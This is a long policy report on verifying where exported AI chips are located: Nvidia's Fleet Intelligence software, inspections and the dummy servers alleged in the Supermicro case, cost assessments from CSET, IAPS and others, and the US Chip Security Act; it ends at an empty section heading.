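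The iPhone is the most encouraging example. Its owner physically holds the device, yet Baker and colleagues found that the publicly known ways of unlocking it work only on long-outdated phones. But Apple has advantages that an export agency lacks. Most owners want the updates, which bring new features as well as security fixes, and anyone who dislikes the restrictions can buy a different phone. A Chinese company that can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips has fewer alternatives.

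Some products are also locked to a region. Brass and Aarne mention printer cartridges that work only in printers from the same region. Someone who defeats that lock gets cheaper ink, but the savings would be too small to pay for a laboratory.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has tried to restrict chips whose owners could make money by removing the restriction. In 2021, cryptocurrency miners, who earn money by running a particular calculation as fast as they can, were buying large numbers of Nvidia graphics cards designed for games. Nvidia responded by selling new cards that detected the calculation used for Ethereum, a leading cryptocurrency, and ran it at about half speed.

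Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one model. In 2022, programmers released mining software that ran the restricted cards at full speed, a few months before Ethereum stopped using mining.

Like smugglers, the miners had the hardware and earned more with every chip they unlocked. The bypass was software, so using it on another card cost almost nothing. An operating licence that depended only on firmware could fail in the same way.

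The comparison is inexact. Petrie expected a firmware licence to be simpler to build than the mining limit, and Nvidia may have put less effort into protecting the supply of gaming cards than it would put into a lock required by law.

### What Nvidia's fleet software measures

Nvidia's location software is a finished product, unlike the H100 prototype. When Reuters revealed the software in December 2025, an Nvidia official said that it estimated a chip's rough location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet-based services.

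In a blog post the next day, Nvidia presented the software as an optional tool for finding overheated, faulty or underused GPUs, and didn't mention smuggling. The company said customers would install the software themselves, and that its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or back doors.

The product is now called Fleet Intelligence, and Nvidia offers it free to the owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre GPUs. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia's launch post, the agent collects data such as power use, temperature, workload and hardware errors, and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. It can't change the server's settings. On newer chips it also collects signed attestation evidence, which Nvidia's verification service checks daily or whenever the customer asks.

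Nvidia's *Get inventory report* lists the data the service can return for each server, including serial numbers, the server's internet address, its country, city and coordinates, and whether its GPUs passed attestation. Passing attestation doesn't confirm the location, because the GPUs' signed evidence doesn't cover it.

The page doesn't explain how the service works out the coordinates. A location based on timed replies, which the official described, would be much harder to fake than one found by looking up the server's internet address in a database.

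Customers can also group servers into "compute zones", which Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* defines as machines in similar locations, such as a data centre or a country. Under the instructions in Nvidia's *Inventory*, customers supply the zone when they enrol a server, so the zone is only the customer's own label. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* nevertheless treated the zones as evidence that the software can detect where hardware is.

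The H100 and H200 don't get the attestation check. Nvidia's installation instructions, *DEB Installation*, limit it to Blackwell and newer chips, although an H100 can produce attestation reports in confidential computing mode. For the older chips, Nvidia has to rely on serial numbers that a program on the holder's own computer sends without a signature from the GPU.

### Audits and missing servers

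A customer can give an auditor an inventory report digitally signed by Nvidia. Nvidia's *Reports* explains that a valid signature proves that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't prove that the locations in the file are correct. The customer can also limit a report to particular groups of servers, so an auditor would need a separate list of the customer's purchases to notice that some chips were missing.

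Software errors could cast suspicion on honest customers. The release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* describe a bug, since fixed, that showed duplicate serial numbers for GB200 chips. An auditor looking for copied serial numbers could have taken this for fraud. Another bug stopped a server from sending its initial inventory if the software couldn't detect one of its GPUs.

Customers can uninstall the agent with a single command. Nvidia's service would then show the server as offline. Customers can set the service to automatically remove servers that stay offline, but it records these removals and still lists the servers in inventory reports. An auditor could therefore see that a server had stopped reporting, but not whether someone had smuggled it, scrapped it or removed the agent. Customers also choose how long the service keeps its data (365 days by default), so the evidence may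 not last.

Nvidia can't use Fleet Intelligence to switch off a smuggled chip, but Tom's Hardware points out that the company could probably use the data to work out how the chip got to China.

### From an option to a requirement

In November 2026, Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to register with the Fleet Intelligence software to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cited Bloomberg.

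On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" companies outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. It described the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. According to ABC News' *Nvidia announces new measures on national security, export control compliance* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to begin appearing before Congress the next day.

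A company that wants more chips now has a reason to keep the agent running. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a base in Malaysia, said the firm would adopt the software if doing so helped its customers get approval to buy GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A shell company set up for a single order, like the Malaysian one, still has no reason to keep the agent running.

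Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. By comparison, the Singaporean company Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. Most of the GPUs covered so far probably belong to companies that volunteered, and those companies are the least likely to be hiding anything. Nvidia's announcement gives no figure for chips found in the wrong place, so the software's value against smuggling remains unknown.

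### Dummy servers for the inspectors

Nvidia also plans to keep visiting customers to check that its products are where they should be. The 2026 indictment of three men linked to Supermicro, including an executive and another senior employee, describes how smugglers might deceive inspectors.

According to the allegations summarised by Avellar and Grunewald, the group had already shipped the real servers illegally to China and then set out non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, for the inspectors to find. One defendant allegedly attended the inspection posing as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

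A server with eight H100s would cost about $400,000 at the price in the Malaysian order, so a smuggler could afford to make a convincing replica. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works and examine the labels for tampering. They also want companies to name their representatives before a visit, so inspectors can check who is showing them around.

An inspector could also have a sample of the chips sign a new random number. A dummy server has no device key, so it couldn't produce a signature by itself. Forwarding the request to the real server in China would add a delay that an inspector standing beside the dummy could easily measure. This test would catch the replicas in the indictment, but not an ordinary computer containing a stolen key. To catch that, the inspector would have to open the server and look for the GPUs.

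Inspectors also need to know how many chips they should find. BIS has the quantities on licence applications and export filings, but these give totals for past shipments and don't show what a data centre holds now. Its general record-keeping rules don't require companies to keep inventory logs, but companies in its Data Center Validated End User programme must keep them and report twice a year.

Other physical checks could avoid the cost of sending an inspector. Officials could watch a live video tour of the data centre, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that a company might stage the tour or use AI to generate the footage. They also propose asking customers to return particular chips at short notice. A smuggler who had sold those chips would have to recover them from China in time. Nobody currently uses such requests to enforce export controls.

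The indictment can't show how often inspections fail, because an undiscovered deception would leave no public record. But if the allegations are true, senior staff at a major server company helped divert its products. An enforcement system that relied on sellers to inspect their own customers could miss that kind of scheme.

### Chips held by a government

The people in these examples all risked losing something if caught, such as a game account, a supplier or their freedom. A government with chips on its own territory has less to fear. It could order its data centres to uninstall Fleet Intelligence and turn inspectors away without needing to build dummy servers.

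Commercial experience can't show how long a chip would withstand attacks by a government laboratory. Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining lasted little more than a year before people trying to earn money from graphics cards defeated it, but Nvidia hadn't designed it to resist a state. The iPhone has a better record, but that record covers only publicly known methods of breaking in. An intelligence agency that found another would have good reason to keep it secret, and could also keep secret a way to unlock AI chips.

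## Expert assessments and cost models

No public trial has tested location checks against real smugglers, so officials deciding whether to require them must rely on expert judgement and cost models. The most detailed assessment is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. They conclude that delay-based checks, with inspections to follow up suspicious results, are the best available way to locate exported chips. They think the US government could introduce them at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but warn of significant shortcomings that they say have received too little attention.

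### Two methods out of five

Under CSET's four criteria, a method should be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Roughly, this means an outsider can confirm the result, the location is precise enough, cheating is hard, and officials can repeat the check when they need to.

The researchers considered five kinds of method, including geolocation, which has three main versions. Only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the others all fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. The table's examples of ways to cheat come from other researchers and the Supermicro indictment.

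| Method | How it works | One way to cheat | Meets CSET's criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the data centre | Set out dummy servers | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The customer sends in selected chips | Bring those chips back from China in time | No |
| Video inspection | Officials watch the data centre remotely | Stage the tour | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software lists the customer's chips | Copy the serial numbers | No |
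| Geolocation by GPS | A receiver uses satellite signals | Transmit fake signals | No |
| Geolocation by network topology | The networks a chip connects to suggest where it is | Route traffic through a permitted country | No |
| Geolocation by delay | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | Answer with a stolen device key | Yes |

"Secure" here means hard to fool rather than impossible to fool, since a determined smuggler could cheat even the two methods that passed. Faking GPS signals is cheap, while extracting a device key from an H100 would probably require a well-equipped laboratory.

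Avellar and Grunewald are more willing than CSET to use the weaker methods. Their list of options that the US government could introduce within about a year includes video tours and asking customers to return selected chips. They rate delay-based checks as highly effective and agree with CSET that these are the best remote method, but CSET applies a stricter test to the alternatives. A company could stage a video tour, but the tour might still help officials decide where to send an inspector.

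CSET recommends that BIS let companies choose their own method at first, and that BIS decide after a testing period whether to require a particular one. Only two methods currently qualify, so companies would have little choice unless they could improve the others.

CSET also wants a single body to know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and to report any chip that is somewhere else. The body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Without it, a server that passed from Supermicro to a distributor, a reseller and then a data centre could disappear while each company assumed another was tracking it.

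To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers and the servers that collect the results. Nvidia, by contrast, runs its Fleet Intelligence service itself and could lose a customer by reporting a missing chip.

### Ten million scenarios

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare inspections with delay-based checks, estimating the cost of each method and how many diverted chips it would detect. Inspections did not detect more chips per dollar than delay-based checks in any scenario. In a companion article on cost, CSET concludes that the most effective system would probably be delay-based checks supplemented by a small number of inspections.

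The large number of scenarios reflects a wide range of assumptions and is little indication of how much data was available. Ten uncertain quantities with five possible values each would give almost 10 million combinations. The result is still useful because the ranking doesn't depend on any single guess within the ranges CSET tried. The ranking could be wrong if the true values lie outside those ranges or if the model leaves out something important.

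Delay-based checks also become more attractive as the number of chips grows. A landmark server can time one more chip at almost no extra cost, but inspectors have to make more visits as companies build more data centres.

Inspections could be cheap, according to an estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank that published Brass and Aarne's report. Its paper *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes random visits in which auditors count the servers and examine a few closely. It estimates that about 70 visits a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase price.

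That comes to 840 visits a year at roughly $3,000 each. The percentage implies a price of $50,000 a chip, the same as in the Malaysian order.

At that price, inspecting 1 million to 5 million chips would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, the same as Avellar and Grunewald's landmark network. With fewer chips, inspections would be cheaper. If delay-based checks detected only half as many diverted chips as inspections, the two methods would cost the same per detected chip with 2 million to 10 million chips to monitor.

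These figures are hard to reconcile with CSET's finding that inspections were never the best option. CSET's scenarios may involve more chips, or they may assume more expensive visits, since $3,000 is not much for sending someone abroad to open servers and write a report.

The cost of inspections also depends heavily on the number of data centres. If a million chips were spread evenly over 140 sites, each would hold about 7,000. With sites chosen at random for each visit, 70 visits a month would give any given site a 95 percent chance of being visited within six months, which matches IAPS's estimate. If the same chips were spread over 1,000 sites, auditors would need about 500 visits a month, at a cost of $18 million a year. Smugglers could raise this cost further by using many small data centres, but that would hardly affect the cost of timing the chips' replies.

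Both calculations also depend on whether a visit or a timed reply exposes a diverted chip. An auditor who mistakes dummy servers for real ones uses up a visit without detecting the diversion. A stolen device key could likewise cause a delay-based check to miss a diverted chip, and if one laboratory learned to extract keys cheaply, it could sell the service to many smugglers.

Counting detected chips also leaves out deterrence. If a check deterred every smuggler, it would detect no diverted chips and score zero per dollar despite working perfectly. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the extra costs of getting around location checks could deter some smuggling, but nobody can know how much.

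### What the cost includes

Cost estimates for delay-based checks depend on what they include. IAPS's 2024 estimate of under $1 million, for example, covered the landmarks but not staff to investigate chips that failed the check.

Chip companies would also have to write and maintain the firmware. Even if existing chips need only an update, as AI Frontiers argues, Nvidia's engineers would still have to secure it and support it for years.

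Besides a landmark network, CSET's proposed system includes a record of where every chip should be, an independent operator, and inspectors to investigate suspicious results. Customers would also have expenses, such as changing their firewalls and answering questions after a false alarm.

Avellar and Grunewald's highest estimate for a year of the landmark network is $12.5 million, the price of 250 H100s at $50,000 each. It is also nearly a quarter of BIS's 2024 enforcement budget of $55 million. Nvidia could easily afford this, but BIS would have to ask Congress for more money or cut back other work.

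### The 2024 workshop

In August 2024, researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy met to discuss hardware-enabled mechanisms. Aidan O'Gara of Oxford, Gabriel Kulp of RAND, Will Hodgkins of the Center for AI Safety and seven colleagues drew on the meeting for *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. They reviewed four mechanisms:

- reports on how someone trained or used an AI model
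- checks or limits on how many chips work together
- location checks
- operating licences

The paper lists possible attacks and open research questions for each but doesn't rank them. It focuses more on what researchers still had to find out than on whether the US government should act immediately.

For location checks, they asked how accurate the results would be near restricted countries, how often honest owners would fail, and whether the system could handle millions of chips. They also asked how it could work in data centres kept offline for security. CSET later found that delay-based checks are feasible, but this doesn't settle all of these questions, since a method can be worth using before anyone knows its error rate in every country.

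Open questions about operating licences include what to measure and how much use each licence should allow. A chip could measure calculations, data transfers or energy use as well as clock cycles. Measuring several of these would make it harder to cheat by tampering with one meter. But a smuggler who could disable the part of the chip that slows it down wouldn't need to tamper with the meters.

The workshop paper identifies a weakness in limits on how many chips can work together. If chips could exchange data freely only within their own group, the groups could still train separate copies of a model and occasionally combine what they had learned. A smuggler would need to break into only a few chips to pass the results between groups, which would be much cheaper than breaking into every chip. Better methods for training across distant data centres would weaken these limits further. The paper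 predicts that such methods will have less effect on location checks and licences, because these apply to each chip wherever the rest of the training happens.

Companies keep selling chips without these mechanisms, so every year of development adds to the number that are harder to govern. The paper therefore considers methods that need major changes to chip designs less promising and places a high value on those that could work on existing chips. This favours delay-based checks and firmware licences, although the paper also says that protecting chips from people who physically have them is essential.

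Kulp had also led RAND's study of licences and limits on groups of chips, published in January 2024. Under the study's version of an operating licence, a chip falls to 1 percent of its normal performance when the licence expires. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, RAND's researchers concluded that the H100's existing protections don't defend the GPU itself against physical attack, and they called for more research on keeping these mechanisms secure when an adversary has the chips.

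The workshop paper and the RAND study are not independent, since Kulp worked on both. James Petrie, who designed two of the licensing schemes, also co-wrote the workshop paper.

### Ratings for 20 mechanisms

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, rates 20 mechanisms from published research on a four-point scale. The top rating, "currently deployable", means a working prototype or product exists. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

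| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Currently deployable |
| Delay-based location checks in software | Near-term |
| Chip registry | Near-term |
| Attestation using existing commercial features | Near-term |
| Location checks in hardware that strongly resists tampering | Requires R&D |
| Attestation that can withstand a government with the chip | Requires R&D |
| Meters on the chip that count its calculations | Requires R&D |
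| FlexHEG's verifiable claims | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| On-chip limits on connections between chips | Speculative |

Location checks and attestation appear twice in the table because their ratings depend on who might cheat. Ansari makes the same distinction for software that recognises AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. One set of programs did this with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested them on disguised training.

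The rating for software location checks seems too low by Ansari's own definition. An H100 prototype existed by July 2025, nine months before the taxonomy came out, and Nvidia had revealed its own location software by December. The rating relies heavily on Brass and Aarne's 2024 report, and a review of published research can quickly fall behind the companies building the technology.

A high rating for technical feasibility also doesn't mean that a mechanism catches smugglers. On-site inspections get the top rating because officials already know how to carry them out. The Supermicro indictment alleges that people tried to deceive inspectors, but that doesn't make inspections less technically feasible.

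Ansari is more sceptical of the locks that Petrie proposes to build into chips. Petrie allows about 40,000 transistors for each lock, which Ansari thinks may be too few once designers add protection against attackers who study the chip's power use or disrupt its voltage to make a check fail. Makers of smart cards and payment terminals have found that such protection takes space, power and design time. Larger locks might still fit on an H100. If each needed five times as many transistors, 10,000 of them would take up 2.5 percent of the chip instead of 0.5 percent.

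Using the performance counters already on Nvidia's chips would be cheaper than adding new meters, but Ansari considers this the weakest option against someone trying to cheat. Engineers designed the counters to help find faults, and firmware can access them. They might be good enough when a cloud company is cooperating with its own government.

The taxonomy's main conclusion is that the mechanisms two rival governments would need most for a treaty, such as secure meters and built-in enforcement, are among the least developed. Aarne, Fist and Withers, cited by Ansari, estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years and that the chips would take a further 4 years to become widespread. If China and other countries develop their own chip industries in that time, the United States and its allies would lose the ability to require these features in nearly all advanced chips.

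### Why the assessments differ

The assessments agree more than their wording suggests. None treats today's chips as secure against a government that has physical possession of them, and none relies on delay-based checks alone. They differ mainly on what the mechanisms would achieve.

| Assessment | How the authors reached it | Main use they had in mind | Judgement on delay-based checks |
|---|---|---|---|
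| CSET | Four criteria and a cost simulation | Finding leads and making smuggling more expensive | Best remote method, with serious limits |
| Avellar and Grunewald | Comparison of methods available within about a year | Enforcing existing export controls | Highly effective |
| O'Gara and colleagues | Expert workshop and published research | Several policies, including agreements between states | Promising, with many open questions |
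| Ansari | Review of published research | Domestic rules and treaties | Near-term in software |

Feldgoise told Tavenner that export enforcement can't prevent all smuggling. The aim is to find and break up large smuggling rings to reduce future diversion. Location checks can help with this even if some smugglers evade them.

Suppose half of all smugglers could fake the replies of every chip they had, and the other half couldn't. The checks would then expose half of the smuggling operations, a large improvement if Epoch AI is right to assume that only about a quarter of smuggling is detected now. But if the US government relied on the same checks to decide which chips to switch off, the smugglers who could fake replies would keep using theirs.

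*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that reliable location checks could let companies keep selling to countries that might otherwise face new export restrictions, but that governments would need to be extremely confident in such mechanisms before removing existing ones.

Ratings are optimistic for export enforcement and pessimistic for treaties mostly because they assume different adversaries. Ansari argues that, against companies and smugglers, a mechanism only has to make cheating more expensive than obeying the rules. Against a government, the aim would be to make tampering leave evidence that inspectors could find later. Ansari thinks even a government would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one, and worries more that it could hide a weakness during design or manufacturing, which could affect every chip.

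This doesn't explain why CSET and Avellar and Grunewald differ in tone, since both focused mainly on smugglers. Avellar and Grunewald compared measures that officials could introduce quickly, and a method can be highly effective by that standard and still miss many diverted chips. CSET also asked whether the benefits would justify the costs, including the work of following up each suspicious result.

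Investigating the alerts could take considerable work. Suppose that smugglers had diverted 20,000 of a million exported chips, and that the checks flagged half of those chips and 1 percent of the rest. BIS would have 10,000 correct alerts and 9,800 false ones. Many would come from the same data centres, so investigators wouldn't have to examine each chip separately. But BIS recently had one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and it would need more people there to act on the alerts before the smugglers moved the chips again.

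## The dispute over a legal requirement

The Chip Security Act would require American chip companies to have a way to check that the AI chips they export haven't been diverted to China or another prohibited country. It is part of the annual defence bill that congressional negotiators released on 8 December 2026, and as of 9 December neither chamber had held a final vote. The industry's main trade association opposes the Act, Beijing has denounced it, and Nvidia has resisted endorsing it. Some of the objections apply more to the original Senate bill of May 2025 than to the version offered in the House in June 2026.

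### What the Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered the Act as an addition to the defence bill in June 2026. U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), his text, directs the Commerce Secretary to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to any other country the Secretary names. Negotiators may have changed details since.

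The Act covers chips, and computers containing them, if they already fall under certain export controls and are designed or marketed for data centres. It leaves out CPUs, network switches and everything inside the United States. It also does little about chips already smuggled into China, because the requirement applies only when a chip is exported or transferred.

Despite the name, a chip security mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip. The Secretary could accept:

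- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site
- periodic statements that no chips are missing, from an American company or another that the Secretary trusts, if an American company keeps continuous control of the chips
- delay-based location checks that use a trusted landmark server
- any other method that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

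The Secretary could require different methods for different regions and companies. For example, a little-known data centre in Malaysia might need both timed checks and visits, while Microsoft might only have to vouch for the chips in its own buildings in Ireland.

| Step | Deadline | If the Act became law on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on methods and costs | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
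| Draft regulations | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule and first requirement | 1 year | 31 December 2027 |
| First review of possible improvements | 2 years | 31 December 2028 |
| Improved methods become compulsory, if the Secretary wants them | 2 years after the review | 31 December 2030 at the latest, after the first review |

The first requirement can use only techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law. In the later reviews, the Secretary would have to estimate the cost of defeating each method on a large scale. Public research on AI chips mostly lacks such estimates.

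The Secretary could also keep a registry of the location and current user of every covered chip, and require companies throughout the supply chain to provide this information. The final rule could require them to tell BIS when a check failed to confirm that a chip was still where it was allowed to be. The companies would first get reasonable time to repair a fault.

The clause on off-switches is narrower than supporters suggest. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, describes it as an explicit ban, but it only prevents anyone from reading the Act as an instruction to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The clause doesn't stop the Secretary from requiring an off-switch under other export laws, and the same list of clauses leaves those powers intact.

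### From May 2025 to the defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the first version of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 8 May 2025. Huizenga and seven colleagues from both parties introduced the House bill a week later. Cotton's version was shorter and stricter than the one in the June 2026 amendment.

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | 1 year |
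| What an exported chip needs | Location verification | Any accepted way to check for diversion |
| Reports to BIS | Compulsory for exporters with credible evidence of diversion or tampering | The Secretary may require them when a check fails |
| Changing how smuggled chips work | The Secretary must study it | The Act doesn't direct the Secretary to require it |
| Extra security features | Compulsory if the Secretary finds them appropriate | The Secretary may require them |
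| Waiver | None | Available if the rules unduly burden American competitiveness and meet other conditions |

The bill changed gradually. A July 2025 draft from the U.S. Congress already included audits and company certifications, and an August draft (U.S. Congress, 2025) extended the deadline to a year. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to the bill-tracking page *HR-3447-119*.

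The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), required reliable checks "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version requires them only as far as they are consistent with the Secretary's own recommendations. A Secretary who disliked location checks could therefore recommend something weaker and then require only that.

Congress passes a defence bill every year, so supporters of other measures try to attach them to it. In 2025, Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort, with White House backing, to remove a different export measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). In 2026, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip measures that lawmakers wanted to include. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee,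 gave the last approval they needed (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the measures gained momentum after revelations about Jensen Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company. US officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, an accusation China denies. The revelations provided no new evidence about whether location checks work.

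Huang testified to the Senate on the day Scott gave his approval. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", Transformer reported. He now told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said Nvidia had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company, Newsweek reported. Nvidia and the Act's supporters now agree that smuggling happens, though Huang's statement doesn't help establish how much.

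### Back doors and off-switches

In July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for Chinese buyers. A back door is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its owner's controls. Transformer suggests that the American tracking proposals had fuelled Chinese concerns. Nvidia responded publicly that its chips have no back doors, kill switches or spyware, and argued that building in such features would be a bad idea.

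CAIS Action Fund replies that a delay-based check is none of these things. It says the owner would know about the software, which couldn't slow the chip down or read the customer's data. This is a fair description of a check in which the chip only signs a random number and returns it. But any new firmware can contain a mistake that an attacker could exploit, so the safety of each check depends on how well its programmers write it. The June amendment lists the risk of new vulnerabilities as a subject for the later reviews, but doesn't explicitly include it in the first report.

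Nvidia has made a similar distinction, writing that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors." But a smuggler is also a user and can switch such a feature off. The Act deals with this by putting the consequences on companies. If a chip in Malaysia stopped responding, its seller might have to report it to BIS, but the chip would keep working.

Foreign customers also have to consider what Congress might do next. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the Act, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate. That would be close to the off-switch that supporters promise the present Act doesn't require. Someone who fully accepts the June clause could still expect location checks to lead to stronger controls. The clause also gives Chinese officials no way to check what is inside a chip.

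### What the government would know

The privacy objection is mainly about the records that location checks would create. CAIS Action Fund argues that data centre operators already collect much more revealing information, such as each GPU's power use, which can show when a company is training a model. It adds that chip companies would keep the location data themselves and would contact the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

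The second part of that reply describes one way of running the system, but the Act would permit others. The Secretary could keep a registry of every covered chip, which might give BIS a list of who operates AI chips around the world, where, and how many. Companies could regard this information as a trade secret, and a foreign government might not want Washington to know how many chips its ministries use. A spy who stole the list would get the same information.

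The June amendment directs the Secretary to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when developing the later, enhanced mechanisms. It also calls for flexibility where a country's laws restrict the transfer of data abroad. It doesn't limit how long the government could keep the records or which agencies could see them. Congress could add such limits without making the location checks less accurate.

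### Whether companies can do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025, the association and other industry groups had asked for a full technical review before any legislation. Opponents also doubted that the original 180-day deadline could be met, since major chip design changes usually take two to three years.

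Foster gave a different account in an interview with MIT Technology Review in November 2026, which Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises. He said that Nvidia's representatives had answered his technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster, who wants the bill to pass, is the only source for this account.

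Even if Foster remembers the conversation exactly, the remark doesn't show how accurate a check would be or how hard it would be to fool. Foster's account also adds little to what outsiders know about the technology, because the public evidence is better. CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as having said that software-based location verification was "technically feasible to develop", engineers have run a check on an H100, and Nvidia now has its own location software. If the account is true, it matters more as evidence that Nvidia was more confident in private than its trade association was in public.

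The two positions don't strictly contradict each other. The association also speaks for companies with fewer resources than Nvidia, and a method can work on one H100 and still produce too many false alarms across millions of chips. But the public evidence rules out the strongest form of the claim, that today's chips can't take part in a location check at all.

The later versions of the Act also give companies other ways to comply. A data centre that keeps its chips off the internet, the trade associations' example of an impossible case, could use audits. Huizenga's amendment doesn't direct the Secretary to require new hardware for location checks, so the two to three years that a redesign takes are no longer a strong objection to the deadline. Writing, testing and distributing secure firmware within a year could still be difficult.

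CAIS Action Fund complains that the industry's demand for proof on a global scale is circular, because nobody can provide that proof until companies deploy the technology. Nvidia has partly solved this problem by requiring foreign neoclouds to run its software. If Nvidia published how often the software gave a wrong location or lost contact with an honest customer's servers, Congress would have some of the evidence the association asked for.

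### Foreign buyers

The Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, warns that tracking could "make U.S. semiconductor companies less competitive". Customers that distrust tracked chips might buy from Huawei, Nvidia's best-known Chinese competitor. If enough did, the United States would lose sales and some of its control over who uses advanced chips.

Supporters expect the opposite. They argue that without a way to find diverted chips, the US government has to refuse sales to whole regions where smuggling is common, and that those refusals already encourage countries to look for Chinese alternatives. With reliable checks, they say, the government could approve more sales.

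However, the Act doesn't promise these approvals. The Secretary would have to tell Congress about any recommendations for more flexible export rules, but could have none. A data centre in Malaysia would accept the checks first and find out later whether buying chips had become easier. Under Aarne, Fist and Withers's proposal for advance market commitments, it would find out before accepting the checks.

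Transformer reported in 2025 that Huawei was still far behind its American competitors in both chip quality and production capacity. A company that wants to train a leading model would lose a lot by leaving Nvidia over a location check, while one that only runs smaller models would lose less. Both would lose less as Chinese chips improve.

Huizenga's amendment allows for this by requiring the Secretary to assess foreign competition every year. The Secretary could waive the requirements, but only after concluding that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security interests, and that existing export powers hadn't dealt with competition from foreign chips not covered by the requirements. Congress would get at least 30 days' notice, with figures to justify the decision. These conditions would make it hard to grant a waiver only because a chip company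 had lost orders.

### Smugglers who plan for the checks

The July 2025 industry letter also predicted that the Act would "come at too great a cost and without achieving its stated goals". A well-funded smuggler might evade the checks with a stolen device key or dummy servers. CSET sees significant shortcomings even in the methods it recommends.

Rehman, a blogger who supports stronger checks and claims no legal expertise, identifies a simpler weakness. The Act describes audits as "periodic", so a company might know when to expect one. It could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived, or borrow chips to replace missing ones. Rehman wants random or very short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections. The word "periodic" would let the Secretary require these but wouldn't make them mandatory.

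Company statements carry a different risk, because the person who signs one may be involved in the smuggling. The Act reduces this risk by accepting statements only where an American company or its subsidiary controls the operation, repair and disposal of the chips. An American cloud company running its own data centre abroad could therefore provide one, but a server maker such as Supermicro could not vouch for machines it had handed over to a customer.

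Supporters can reply that the checks are worthwhile even if some smugglers evade them, but only if the Secretary chooses demanding methods. A rule that let a new shell company arrange its own annual audit would have given the broker behind the Malaysian order little trouble, since the chips left for China within weeks.

### Chips that Chinese companies use from abroad

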